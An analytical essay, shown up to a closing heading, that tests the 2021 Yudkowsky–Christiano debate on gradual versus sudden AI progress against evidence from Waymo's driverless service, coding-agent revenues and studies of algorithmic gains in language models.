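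Waymo has had interruptions too, including a pause of more than two months in 2026 when it stopped using freeways. It began to return to them at the end of July. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used figures from the state regulator to follow the effects. Waymo's California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record 357,000 in September. In mid-August the regulator approved a large expansion, including service in Sacramento and San Diego.

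In his 2021 comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky predicted that AGI technology would be good enough to drive cars, but that rules would keep those cars off the roads unless the technology could also manipulate officials. Rules did delay driverless service in California, but they explain much less in Arizona, which required little of driverless companies. Waymo could sell driverless rides there from 2020, yet two and a half years later it was giving only 10,000 a week across all its cities. Christiano had predicted that existing AI would be slow to deploy, powerful AI would be fast, and the systems between them would fall in between. Waymo's first six years of driverless service fit the slow end of that range.

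### How safe the cars are

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The 85 percent reduction in the table comes from a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, and the later figures come from its public updates.

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death |
| --- | --- | --- |
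| January 2025 | 57 million | 85% |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% |

The latest reduction, from Waymo's data page, is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Two more crashes would have lowered the reduction to 91 percent, so the improvement since late 2025 may be partly luck. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even this distance is too short to compare deaths reliably.

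Waymo publishes the data about its own cars, but federal rules require it to report crashes, and other researchers can check its figures against the public records. The figures for human drivers leave out freeways and allow for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The figures are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than people where they operate, but little evidence of how safe they would be elsewhere, such as on snowy country roads.

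### Uneven skills

According to the "uneven skills" argument, the first self-driving cars safe enough to drive everywhere might be so much better than people at noticing bicycles that cycling would suddenly become much safer.

Waymo's crash data show much the same unevenness.

| Crashes with an injury, up to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
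| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so the small improvement in the last row may reflect other people's driving more than a weakness in Waymo's.

A Waymo is about seven times safer for cyclists than a human driver, an 86 percent reduction in injuries, but cities have not seen a similar drop in their totals. If driverless cars did 1 percent of a city's driving, they would prevent fewer than 1 percent of its cyclist injuries, and if they did half, they would prevent 43 percent. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 0.006 percent of all American driving. Although the gain on any one trip is sudden, the gain across a city builds up gradually because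 the company has to buy the cars and open each new area.

Automatic braking has also given drivers some of the benefit of a computer's speed, which AI Impacts thought was impossible while a person was still steering. According to the newsletter *Tech History*, the system has only a few hundred milliseconds to act, too little time to ask the driver, so it brakes on its own. Volvo began selling a version that detects cyclists in 2013, years before anyone could hail a driverless taxi.

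### A poor partner for the machine

Automatic braking works because the person drives and the system acts only in an emergency. Supervised driving reverses these roles, and people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Suppose software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert supervisor catches 99 out of 100, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. If the software improves until it makes a mistake only every 100,000 miles, a typical owner will see one about every eight years. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention may catch only half of these, so one gets through every 200,000 miles. The car is then only twice as safe, even though the software makes mistakes a hundredth as often.

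In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but did not correctly identify her or predict her path. The employee at the wheel was looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

Google had seen the danger earlier. Around 2013 its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways under supervision. Cameras showed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. Google dropped the product and decided to build only cars that needed no supervision. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton, two specialists in how people work with machines, recommend the same approach for dangerous work in general. Their "cliff-edge"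 principle is that designers should hold automation back until it can take over the whole task.

Christiano's third step is that someone will build the worse version if it is easier to build and nearly as good. Google built a worse version, found it was not nearly as good and put it aside, while Tesla sold its own. If every company followed the cliff-edge principle, automation would jump on the day of release even though the software had improved smoothly.

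People can still make up for what a self-driving car can't do when the car can wait for them. A driverless Waymo at a confusing road closure can stop and request help from a remote team. Hubbard reports 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. AI Impacts' reply that people can work alongside a partly able machine is therefore right when a person can take their time to answer, but not when someone has to notice and correct a mistake within a second.

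### Overtaking the human driver

The "human-competition threshold" argument is that a machine slightly worse than people might earn little, while one slightly better might take over their jobs. AI Impacts replied that human skill varies, and that even one person's job would have no sharp threshold unless an employer had to choose between the person and the machine.

A taxi company faces that choice because a taxi has only one driver's seat. The threshold is also higher than AI Impacts' argument suggests. States license nervous beginners and people with long records of crashes, but the public would be unlikely to accept a driverless taxi that drove no better than they do. Human drivers vary widely in skill, but self-driving cars could not start by replacing the worst ones.

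Variation between driving tasks did make deployment more gradual. Waymo started on the wide, dry streets around Phoenix, expanded to San Francisco, and later added freeways. Each setting required a different level of ability, and the company reached those levels over several years.

Outperforming human drivers on safety did not lead to immediate widespread use either. Waymo's researchers found that its cars had fewer injury crashes in their first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, than human drivers would have had. Rides doubled about every five months between May 2023 and April 2025, and eWeek calculated that Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026 at that rate. In February 2026 it was providing just over 400,000 a week. Three years after those first safety results, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo brought in 0.29 percent of the company's sales.

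### When the last person leaves

Another argument for a jump says that output shoots up when people leave a process completely. Suppose a job takes a person one hour, and software can do a share *f* of it in no time at all. The person still needs 1 − *f* of an hour for the rest, so

speed compared with a person working alone = 1 / (1 − f)

If the software does 90 percent of the job, the work goes 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent it goes 100 times as fast. At 100 percent the formula puts no limit on the speedup, so the last 1 percent seems to matter more than everything before it.

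Part of this jump comes from the assumption that software takes no time. If it needs a share *m* of the time that a person would take for the same work, then

speed = 1 / (1 − f + f × m)

| Share of the job done by software | Speed if software takes no time | Speed if software takes 1% of a person's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 91 |
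| 100% | no limit | 100 |

With this small change, going from 99 to 100 percent only doubles the speed. How *f* grows over time also matters. If the human share of the job halves every year, the speed in the first formula doubles every year, which is quick but steady. If *f* instead rises by ten percentage points a year, the speed is 5 in the eighth year, 10 in the ninth, and unlimited in the tenth.

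Christiano expected no such jump, because the last person to leave would be adding only a little. Once software could do the last part of the work at all, even if less well than a person, an owner would keep people only while the improvement they made was worth the delay, and dropping them would then change little. Yudkowsky did not consider the question very relevant to his own view, but he said that Christiano's account poorly described how people left top-level Go or how horses left road transport, where there was no stage in which a horse added a little to an engine.

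Some economists also expect a sharp change when automation becomes complete. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* models jobs made up of several steps. Automating some of the steps increases demand for people to do the rest, and the scarcity of people then limits growth. Once machines can do every step, people are no longer needed for production and instead compete with the machines. *O-Ring Automation* (2026) adds that if a product's quality depends on multiplying the quality of every task, firms may adopt automation in large steps even when the machines improve smoothly. In that model, workers can spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, but a supervising driver saves no time because watching the road takes as long as driving.

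Driving doesn't fit the speed formula directly, since a driverless taxi crosses town no faster than any other. Automation instead changes how much human time each hour of driving takes. A test car with a safety driver needs one hour of human time per hour of driving, whether the software handles 50 or 99.9 percent of the road. In the formula's terms, *f* stays at zero until the car runs without a safety driver, when it jumps.

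The California figures allow a rough estimate of how much driving each hour of remote help supported. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter of 2026. If they averaged 15 miles per hour and each remote stop took two minutes of a helper's time, the cars drove for 2.2 million hours and the helpers worked for about 5,400, which is about 400 hours of driving per hour of help. Both assumptions are guesses, and the company also pays people to wait for calls and to clean, charge and rescue the cars. But even 40 hours of driving per hour of work would be a large increase from one.

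Christiano's reply therefore fails for the individual car, where the need for a safety driver was a sharp bottleneck. It works better for taxi services as a whole, because Waymo removed its safety drivers one area at a time and has added cars gradually. The remaining human involvement has not fallen recently; Hubbard found 4.9 remote stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

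### Who paid for the unfinished versions

Customers paid for partly able systems, but mainly ones that left a person driving or supervising. Mobileye's 2023 sales exceeded a year's sales for Waymo's whole division at its 2026 rate. When Ford stopped funding Argo, it moved the money into driver assistance, and General Motors did the same when it gave up on Cruise's taxis. Both companies found the less able product a better business than the one they had been aiming for. This supports Christiano's claim that people will build and sell weaker systems, but not his claim that those systems will have nearly the same effect as stronger ones.

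Nobody could make money from a taxi that almost drove itself, so investors paid for that stage in the hope of what would follow. They are still funding Waymo, which raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion and borrowed another $5 billion in October. AI Impacts' theory of investment predicts something like this, with developers spending so much to cross a valuable threshold that the first products across it are no great bargain. The division lost $5.50 for every dollar of sales in the third quarter, and Waymo's cars drove almost 48 percent of their California miles without a passenger.

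## Coding assistants from 2021 to 2026: intermediate systems that people paid for

If useful weaker systems were going to arrive anywhere before AGI, programming was a likely place. A programmer can read what a machine suggests and delete it if it is wrong, so even a weak assistant may save time, and nobody needs a permit to use one. By contrast, software that can almost drive a taxi saves the taxi company nothing, because somebody still has to sit in the car.

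When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in September 2021, the newest such system was Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on computer code. It powered GitHub Copilot, which had opened to a limited number of programmers that June and suggested the next few lines as they typed. Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would make programming much faster well before the end of the world. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly and at a surprisingly high level, since the best assistant on sale before it had been useless. He expected more sudden jumps and some imitators.

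Christiano replied that Codex was useless too. He agreed that it was a far better demonstration than anything before it, but said that models of this kind improved steadily as developers made them larger. He thought the important question was whether someone would build the first version before or after such models became a really big deal, and his answer was somewhat before.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano guessed that Codex's income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and lots of programmers adopted it. He might have bet on "literally anything else" but Christiano's forecast. They did not agree on terms. Yudkowsky also worried that income was a poor measure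 of usefulness, because competition can hold prices down however much customers gain.

### From suggested lines to finished jobs

GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, at $10 a month. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year before ChatGPT launched, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI retired the original Codex in 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for an *agent*, a system that can write, run and correct a program with little supervision. Anthropic launched a coding agent, Claude Code, the same year.

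Outsiders have tracked Claude Code's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The 2025 figures below come from Asplund's *Anthropic's ChatGPT* and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Most of the 2026 figures come from *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* by 字母榜 (2026), a Chinese technology publication. Several of the figures are estimates.

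| Date | Claude Code's annualised revenue |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | about $17 million |
| July 2025 | $400 million |
| Late 2025 | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| End of March 2026 | over $6 billion |
| End of April 2026 | over $10 billion |
| June 2026 | over $14 billion |
| 10 August 2026 | $15.1 billion |

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses are spending $34 billion a year on AI coding tools in 2026, 7.7 times as much as the year before. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) attributes $24 billion of this to Claude Code and the new Codex, up from about $1 billion. Independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition took the other $10 billion, nearly three times their sales a year earlier. Menlo bases its estimates partly on a survey of almost 400 American business decision-makers. It also owns shares in Anthropic,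 so it has an interest in the market looking large.

Anthropic's accounts are firmer evidence. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. These figures cover everything the company sells, not only coding products.

Prices now depend mostly on how much work the AI does. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's prospectus, that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each business user who does not write code, while 11,900 customers have passed $100,000. The 40 percent is the saving per task compared with the previous model, Opus 5, which Anthropic released in late July. Christiano had expected the cost of each task to fall in this way.

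Customers do not always want the most capable model. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) gives figures from Ramp, which issues payment cards to 70,000 businesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's expensive top model, Fable 5, accounted for 8 percent of these businesses' spending on Anthropic models, and the cheaper Opus 4.8 for 28 percent. The slightly worse model was good enough for most of what these businesses were buying. This is some of the most direct support for the second step of Christiano's argument, that a slightly worse AI has almost as much effect.

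### How smooth the growth was

Yudkowsky and Christiano never decided how to distinguish smooth income growth from jumpy growth. Claude Code's revenue growth looks jumpy on its own. It was about 30 percent a month from July 2025 to February 2026 and about 54 percent a month from then until June, but only about 8 percent in total from June to 10 August. Codex was gaining on Claude Code by then, growing 20.8 percent in four weeks while Claude Code grew 5.2 percent. Their combined growth was therefore steadier than that of either product.

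The line for all business spending on using AI is steadier still. Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, gives these annual rates:

| Year | Business spending on using AI | Growth over the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $1.7 billion | |
| 2024 | $8.5 billion | 5.0 times |
| 2025 | $33 billion | 3.9 times |
| 2026 (September) | $176.8 billion | 5.4 times |

From 2023 to 2025, spending grew about 4.4-fold a year. By AI Impacts' formula, the 2026 figure is only about seven weeks ahead of that trend. But this test is easy to pass, because ten years of growth at that rate would multiply spending by almost 3 million. Spending would have had to exceed world economic output to get ten years ahead of the trend.

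Christiano proposed a more demanding test in the discussion that followed the debate. He expected the value of machine translation to grow more like twofold a year than tenfold, and guessed that most of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when the value less than tripled. Business spending on AI fails that test because it more than tripled every year.

His forecast for Codex did worse. If its revenue had started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year, it would have reached $320 million in 2026. The two leading coding agents take in about 75 times as much. Christiano was right that people would pay for a long series of improving assistants, but he greatly underestimated how fast revenue would grow. Yudkowsky's less specific view fit what happened, but it would also have fit five years of stagnation, so he deserves only a little credit. Christiano complained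 about this at the time, saying that anyone who wants to claim that events proved them right must say something in advance about what they expect.

The acceleration in 2026 may have come from coding agents crossing a threshold. You and Bye suggest that the agents became good enough to matter around November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Menlo thinks this was the first model that could carry out complex, multi-step jobs without much supervision. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, traffic from agents tripled in the week after the release. It overtook traffic from people in February 2026 and then grew another 37-fold by the time of Menlo's report. OpenRouter is only one channel, but its initial rise in agent traffic was sudden.

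Coding agents just below this threshold were already useful, unlike an aeroplane that could not quite cross the Atlantic. Claude Code was earning about $1 billion a year when Opus 4.5 came out, and people were using the earlier versions for shorter jobs and checking the results. Christiano had argued that if a world-ending system could come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should too. No coding product has done that, although growth from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year leaves competitors and governments little time to adjust.

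The developers' profits didn't jump with their sales. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when its expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. The company mainly blamed expensive computing power rented at short notice, and $2 billion of the expenses came from matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. As with Waymo, this is roughly what AI Impacts' theory of investment predicts.

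### The bet on trillions

Christiano's case against a jump relies on AI becoming a crowded field, with research spending growing from about $10 billion a year in 2021 to perhaps trillions. He thought hundreds of billions in investment would already make it hard, though possible, for one group to pull ahead.

Menlo estimates that customers now spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that companies spend on developing models. This implies about $104 billion a year for development, roughly ten times Christiano's figure for 2021, if the two figures cover the same things. Another tenfold increase would bring it to about $1 trillion. AI is a far more crowded field than computer Go was before AlphaGo, but it has not yet reached the level Christiano based his forecast on.

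The ratio of 1.7 to 1 fits his expectation that research would rarely produce something worth far more than it cost. But the $1.70 is what customers pay, before subtracting the cost of running the models, so it doesn't measure the developers' profit or the customers' benefit.

Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in future spending, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments for computing. This total covers more than one year, and much of it will pay for serving customers rather than for research.

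Christiano thought AI could bring in a few hundred billion dollars a year just from money that companies already spent on developing technology. Revenue is now approaching that level, but Menlo finds that 55 percent of the spending comes from new budgets rather than existing ones for software or staff.

Christiano's forecast also depended on timing. Yudkowsky asked whether it would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055". Christiano answered that if this meant a civilisation rebuilding the solar system, his prediction would have been wrong, because important assumptions behind it would have failed. His argument therefore depends partly on how much has been invested by a given date, and anyone who expects AGI before the trillions are invested has less reason to rely on it.

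### How much customers gain

Spending shows that people expect AI to be useful, but faster coding need not speed up software production as much. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding three times as fast and changes nothing else, the release takes about 73 hours, so a firm can produce 36 percent more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 67 percent more, because the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, would still take 60 hours.

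Christiano had forecast that AI would at some stage double the speed of AI research, and Yudkowsky asked him whether that included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he meant the improvement in overall output, with all the real bottlenecks included. By that standard, the 36 percent in the example would count towards his doubling, but the threefold speed-up in coding would not.

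Surveys of organisations show a gap between AI use and results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) describes the latest global survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Eighty percent said it had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

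The 37 percent counts firms equally whether AI added a little to their profit or a lot, so it could miss growing benefits. The share of respondents who reported a significant effect, worth at least 5 percent of operating profit, also stayed flat at about 6 percent. Many firms do not know how much they gain from AI. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), only 10 percent of the organisations surveyed had a finance-reviewed figure for the return on their AI infrastructure.

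Some of the benefit may reach customers without appearing in accounts. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because its own staff could build it with coding agents. Such a firm saves money but the software seller loses a sale, so the economy gains less than the firm does.

### How long useful systems take to spread

*Deployment lag* is the time between when a system can do something and when people widely use it for that. A long lag is a problem for Christiano's argument, because if a weaker AI needs ten years to spread and a much stronger one arrives after two, the weaker one will not have transformed the world first. He answered that lag shrinks as AI becomes more powerful, so moderately powerful systems take a moderate amount of time to deploy.

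Yudkowsky thought the main obstacles were regulation and bureaucracy, which a somewhat cleverer AI would not remove. If governments cared so much about doubling output, he said, they could open their borders and let people build houses. He expected them to obstruct AIs that build houses as they obstruct human builders. Flawless machine translation might come years before AGI, but language is only one of the barriers to trade and migration. He also argued that an improvement succeeds in the economy only if it is strong enough to get around the authorities. A digital currency 10 percent better than e-gold, an early one that ran into legal trouble, would have failed, whereas Bitcoin succeeded.

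Christiano listed less restricted areas, including factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things. He added that AI could have huge economic effects even if most people did not adopt it. Google already made up about 1 percent of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers might grow to 10 or 20 percent.

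Programming is a good place to look for short lags, and Yudkowsky had named Codex as the kind of lightly regulated product whose revenue might suddenly jump. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in 2023. Claude Code reached that figure within six months of launch. This fits Christiano's claim that stronger systems spread faster, but Claude Code also had an easier start because many programmers had already used AI assistants and many companies were already paying for them.

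The distribution of spending gives Yudkowsky some support. Businesses spend $34 billion on AI for coding and $3.7 billion on AI for healthcare, a far larger but heavily regulated industry. Regulation may not fully explain the gap. Menlo's explanation is that agents work best where they can act freely and check their results, and a programmer can test code in seconds while a doctor may wait months to see whether a treatment has worked.

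Even in programming, organisations adopt agents more slowly than the sales figures suggest. Only about two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation used coding agents on a large scale. Among those at the largest companies, the share was 31 percent. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) notes that spending is growing faster than the number of organisations that pay. Much of the growth must therefore come from existing customers buying more. This growth can be very fast, because a firm that has approved an agent for one job can run it overnight on twenty others without signing up again.

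### Why cheap copying is not enough

According to the "deployment scaling" argument, if a developer can copy an AI at almost no cost, lag should disappear and the first good version should cause a jump. AI Impacts replied that each copy usually replaces something only slightly worse. It added that nearly every product takes much more effort to develop than to repeat, so if that alone caused jumps, they would be everywhere.

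OpenAI's agents for coding and office work grew from 6 million users in July 2026 to about 20 million in late August. A product that needed factories could not have grown that fast. But many of these people could already use an earlier version or a rival's agent, so they gained only the new agent's improvement over that one.

Running the copies also costs money. Anthropic's computing bill contributed to its third-quarter loss, and about one in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited how much AI their organisation used.

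The spending figures also weaken the related "train vs. test" argument, that the computers used to train the first AGI could run a vast number of copies. Customers already spend more on using AI than developers spend on building it. If a developer with $104 of computing for development and $177 for customers moved all the development computing to customers, the amount of AI at work would rise by about 60 percent. The shares of computing power differ from the shares of spending. Each new copy might also be much more capable than the old ones, but then the improvement in the model would cause the jump, as AI Impacts maintained.

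Such an improvement could spread quickly. In VentureBeat's survey, 81 percent of the organisations running AI said that the specialised chips they used sat idle at least half the time. A much better model could use that spare capacity if it could run on those chips.

### Models that few people can use

Christiano argued that someone would build the slightly weaker system first. The public may not be able to use that system, however. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in 2021, when he compared Codex with the assistants already in use rather than with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Progress could look like a jump to people outside a laboratory even if its staff saw it as gradual.

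Laboratories use AI to build later AI systems. Anthropic disclosed in May 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's business plan centered on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

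The incentives that lead companies to sell AI could also lead them to keep it for their own use. For example, an hour of computing might earn a laboratory $5 from customers but speed up its next model by an amount worth $8 if its own researchers used it. The laboratory would then prefer to use the AI itself. Yudkowsky gave another reason for secrecy, which is that a group might have an AI powerful enough to attract unwelcome attention but not powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe, so it might wait and show nobody.

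Private use does not contradict Christiano's view, because he counted the automation of AI research among the large effects he expected. When he said that things would get crazy before the end, he meant events such as Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Outsiders could see the purchases of chips and electricity even if they could not try the models. But they would learn less about what the AI could do, and they could not test safety methods on it.

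The gap also widens when progress speeds up. A private model that stays three months ahead of the one a laboratory sells is about 19 percent more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. The public would still receive every intermediate system, but could infer less from each one about the laboratory's current private model.

Competition limits how long a laboratory can hold back a model. Anthropic's spending commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it has to keep selling. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic lost ground that quarter because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's newest one was impressive. But the Ramp figures suggest that this pressure is weaker for the most capable models. If customers spend 28 percent of their money on a cheaper model and 8 percent on the most capable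 one, a laboratory that withheld the most capable one would give up only a small part of its sales.

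## Large language models and the search for a missing ingredient

Every leading coding agent runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and is then trained further to do useful work. These models have improved in steps that customers could see and pay for. But if AGI needs something that no language model has, their steady improvement is a poor guide to how AGI will arrive.

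AI Impacts called this possibility "one algorithm", and Christiano called it "secret sauce". The argument runs as follows:

1. General ability depends on a single insight, simple enough for someone to find more or less all at once.
2. AI without the insight stays weak or narrow, however much people refine it.
3. AI will therefore become far more capable soon after someone finds the insight.
4. If people already own much more computing power than the new method needs, they can run it on a huge scale straight away, and the jump will be larger.

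People often call the situation in the fourth step a hardware overhang. Rob Bensinger said in 2019 that some people at MIRI, including Nate Soares, suspected the world might already be in one. The fourth step depends on the others. As AI Impacts pointed out, if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it. Hardware can cause a jump only if using more of it suddenly becomes profitable, as it would if someone found the missing algorithm.

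### Simple ideas in a crowded field

AI Impacts listed three reasons to think that intelligence is conceptually simple. First, it evolved fairly quickly. Second, some people suspect that a large class of intellectual work requires little more than the mental moves used to play Go and some way of handling many different contexts. Third, deep learning may already be the algorithm for intelligence, needing only more hardware and some adjustment.

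The third reason mostly supports gradual progress, because if people already have the algorithm, they have no insight left to find and can add hardware a little at a time. AI Impacts replied to the other two that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Even if simple inventions cause more jumps than complicated ones, the chance that any one of them causes a jump would seem low.

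Christiano also thought that key insights had played a relatively small part in earlier applications of AI, and he asked for the best historical counterexamples. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, Yudkowsky lists humans, fission weapons, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel and work on stability, and, for text prediction, the transformer. AlphaFold 2 is a poor example of a key insight because, by Yudkowsky's own account, it combined many known techniques.

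A reader of the 2018 essay proposed a more exact version of the idea, based on how a program's work grows with the size of the problem. A simple way of sorting a list compares every item with every other, so a list of *n* items takes about n² steps. A better method takes about n × log₂ n, which makes it 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. If AI research is still using the slow kind of method for some crucial task, a single discovery could make a vast difference, especially if fast computers are already available.

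Christiano knew of no such discovery that had made a large economic difference. He said he would probably change his mind a good deal if they were common, and that even one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff. The reader's only example was an unpublished result of their own, and they conceded that such a leap would happen at most once or twice on a problem many people care about.

### Generality at the expense of speed

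Another version of the argument concerns *universality*, by which Christiano meant an AI's ability to reach any level of capability by learning on its own, given enough time. People below the threshold for universality need outside help to keep improving. If AI crosses the threshold late, when it is already very good at many other things, it might improve explosively.

Christiano thought this picture came from imagining a weak AI as a person with a handicap that slowly shrinks to nothing. Real designers try to make each system as useful as they can. If universality is very valuable, they will give up speed or low cost to get it early, so the first universal systems will be slow, expensive and not very capable. He believed that researchers in 2018 could have built a universal AI if they had tried, but that it would have been too slow to be worth building.

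Yudkowsky could not see what that last claim had to do with the speed of takeoff. He also pointed out that even a crude general AI would not be weak at everything. When our ancestors began to think in a general way, they could not write code as well as Codex or do exact arithmetic, and they had no access to their own source code.

Language models have fit Christiano's description fairly well in that their breadth came before their quality. GPT-3 would attempt almost any task that someone could put into words, but it did most of them badly. This breadth may not be universality in his sense, however, since a model that has read about everything may still be unable to keep learning without limit. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that GPT-3's generality was shallow can argue that language models have not yet come near the threshold that matters.

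### Where the gains in language models came from

If single insights matter so much, the history of language models should contain some. One way to look for them is to measure how much less computing power a newer method needs to train a model of the same quality. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls such savings software progress, because they can come from better data as well as from better algorithms. An earlier estimate, from 2024, put the total saving between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

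Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which changes were responsible for that progress. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the change from an older type of network, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 given by multiplying the separate results, because the improvements overlap.

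Before 2017, most language models used the LSTM, which reads words one after another and carries a memory forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, lets a network connect any word in a passage directly with any other. Its advantage over the LSTM grew as Gundlach and colleagues trained larger models. The only other change they found whose value depended on scale was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022. Until then, developers had been putting too much of their extra computing power into bigger models and too little into more training text.

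| Change | Estimated saving in computing power at the scale of 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times |
| The other changes they counted, together | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88 percent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress had been less smooth than exponential trends imply, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design.

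These results are extrapolated far beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Few people have tried to get the best out of large LSTMs, so the older design may have been better than these results suggest. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, among other things, could explain the difference.

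Even so, this is the best evidence in the history of language models for something like a missing ingredient. One idea produced most of the improvement, and it did so by changing how performance grows with computing power, as the reader of Christiano's essay had described. It also had an enormous economic impact.

But the transformer did not cause a large discontinuity. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2017, it was worth about a 77-fold increase in computing power. They cite a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the computing power used to train notable models, so the transformer's gain equaled about three years of growth. A new idea would have to be worth more than a million-fold increase to equal ten years of growth at that rate. The rest of the transformer's advantage appeared gradually, as developers built bigger models.

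The gains after the transformer look more scattered. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated improvements in training text from improvements in the models between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 a typical public collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words), taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Newer collections draw on the whole internet, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help a model learn. Patel and Han found that better data contributed most of the progress, but they called it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Their starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding.

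DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, also owed its efficiency to several changes at once. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the model's final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while a large Meta model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. The most helpful changes were those that work best at large scale.

Developers also train models to reason by rewarding them for reaching correct answers after working through a problem at length. Gundlach and colleagues left this method out of their experiments, but they cite an estimate that it improved models as much as using about ten times more computing power in ordinary training. Training compute usually takes about 20 months to grow that much. This is a big improvement for one idea, but reasoning models also cost more to run.

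### Whether the trends have bent

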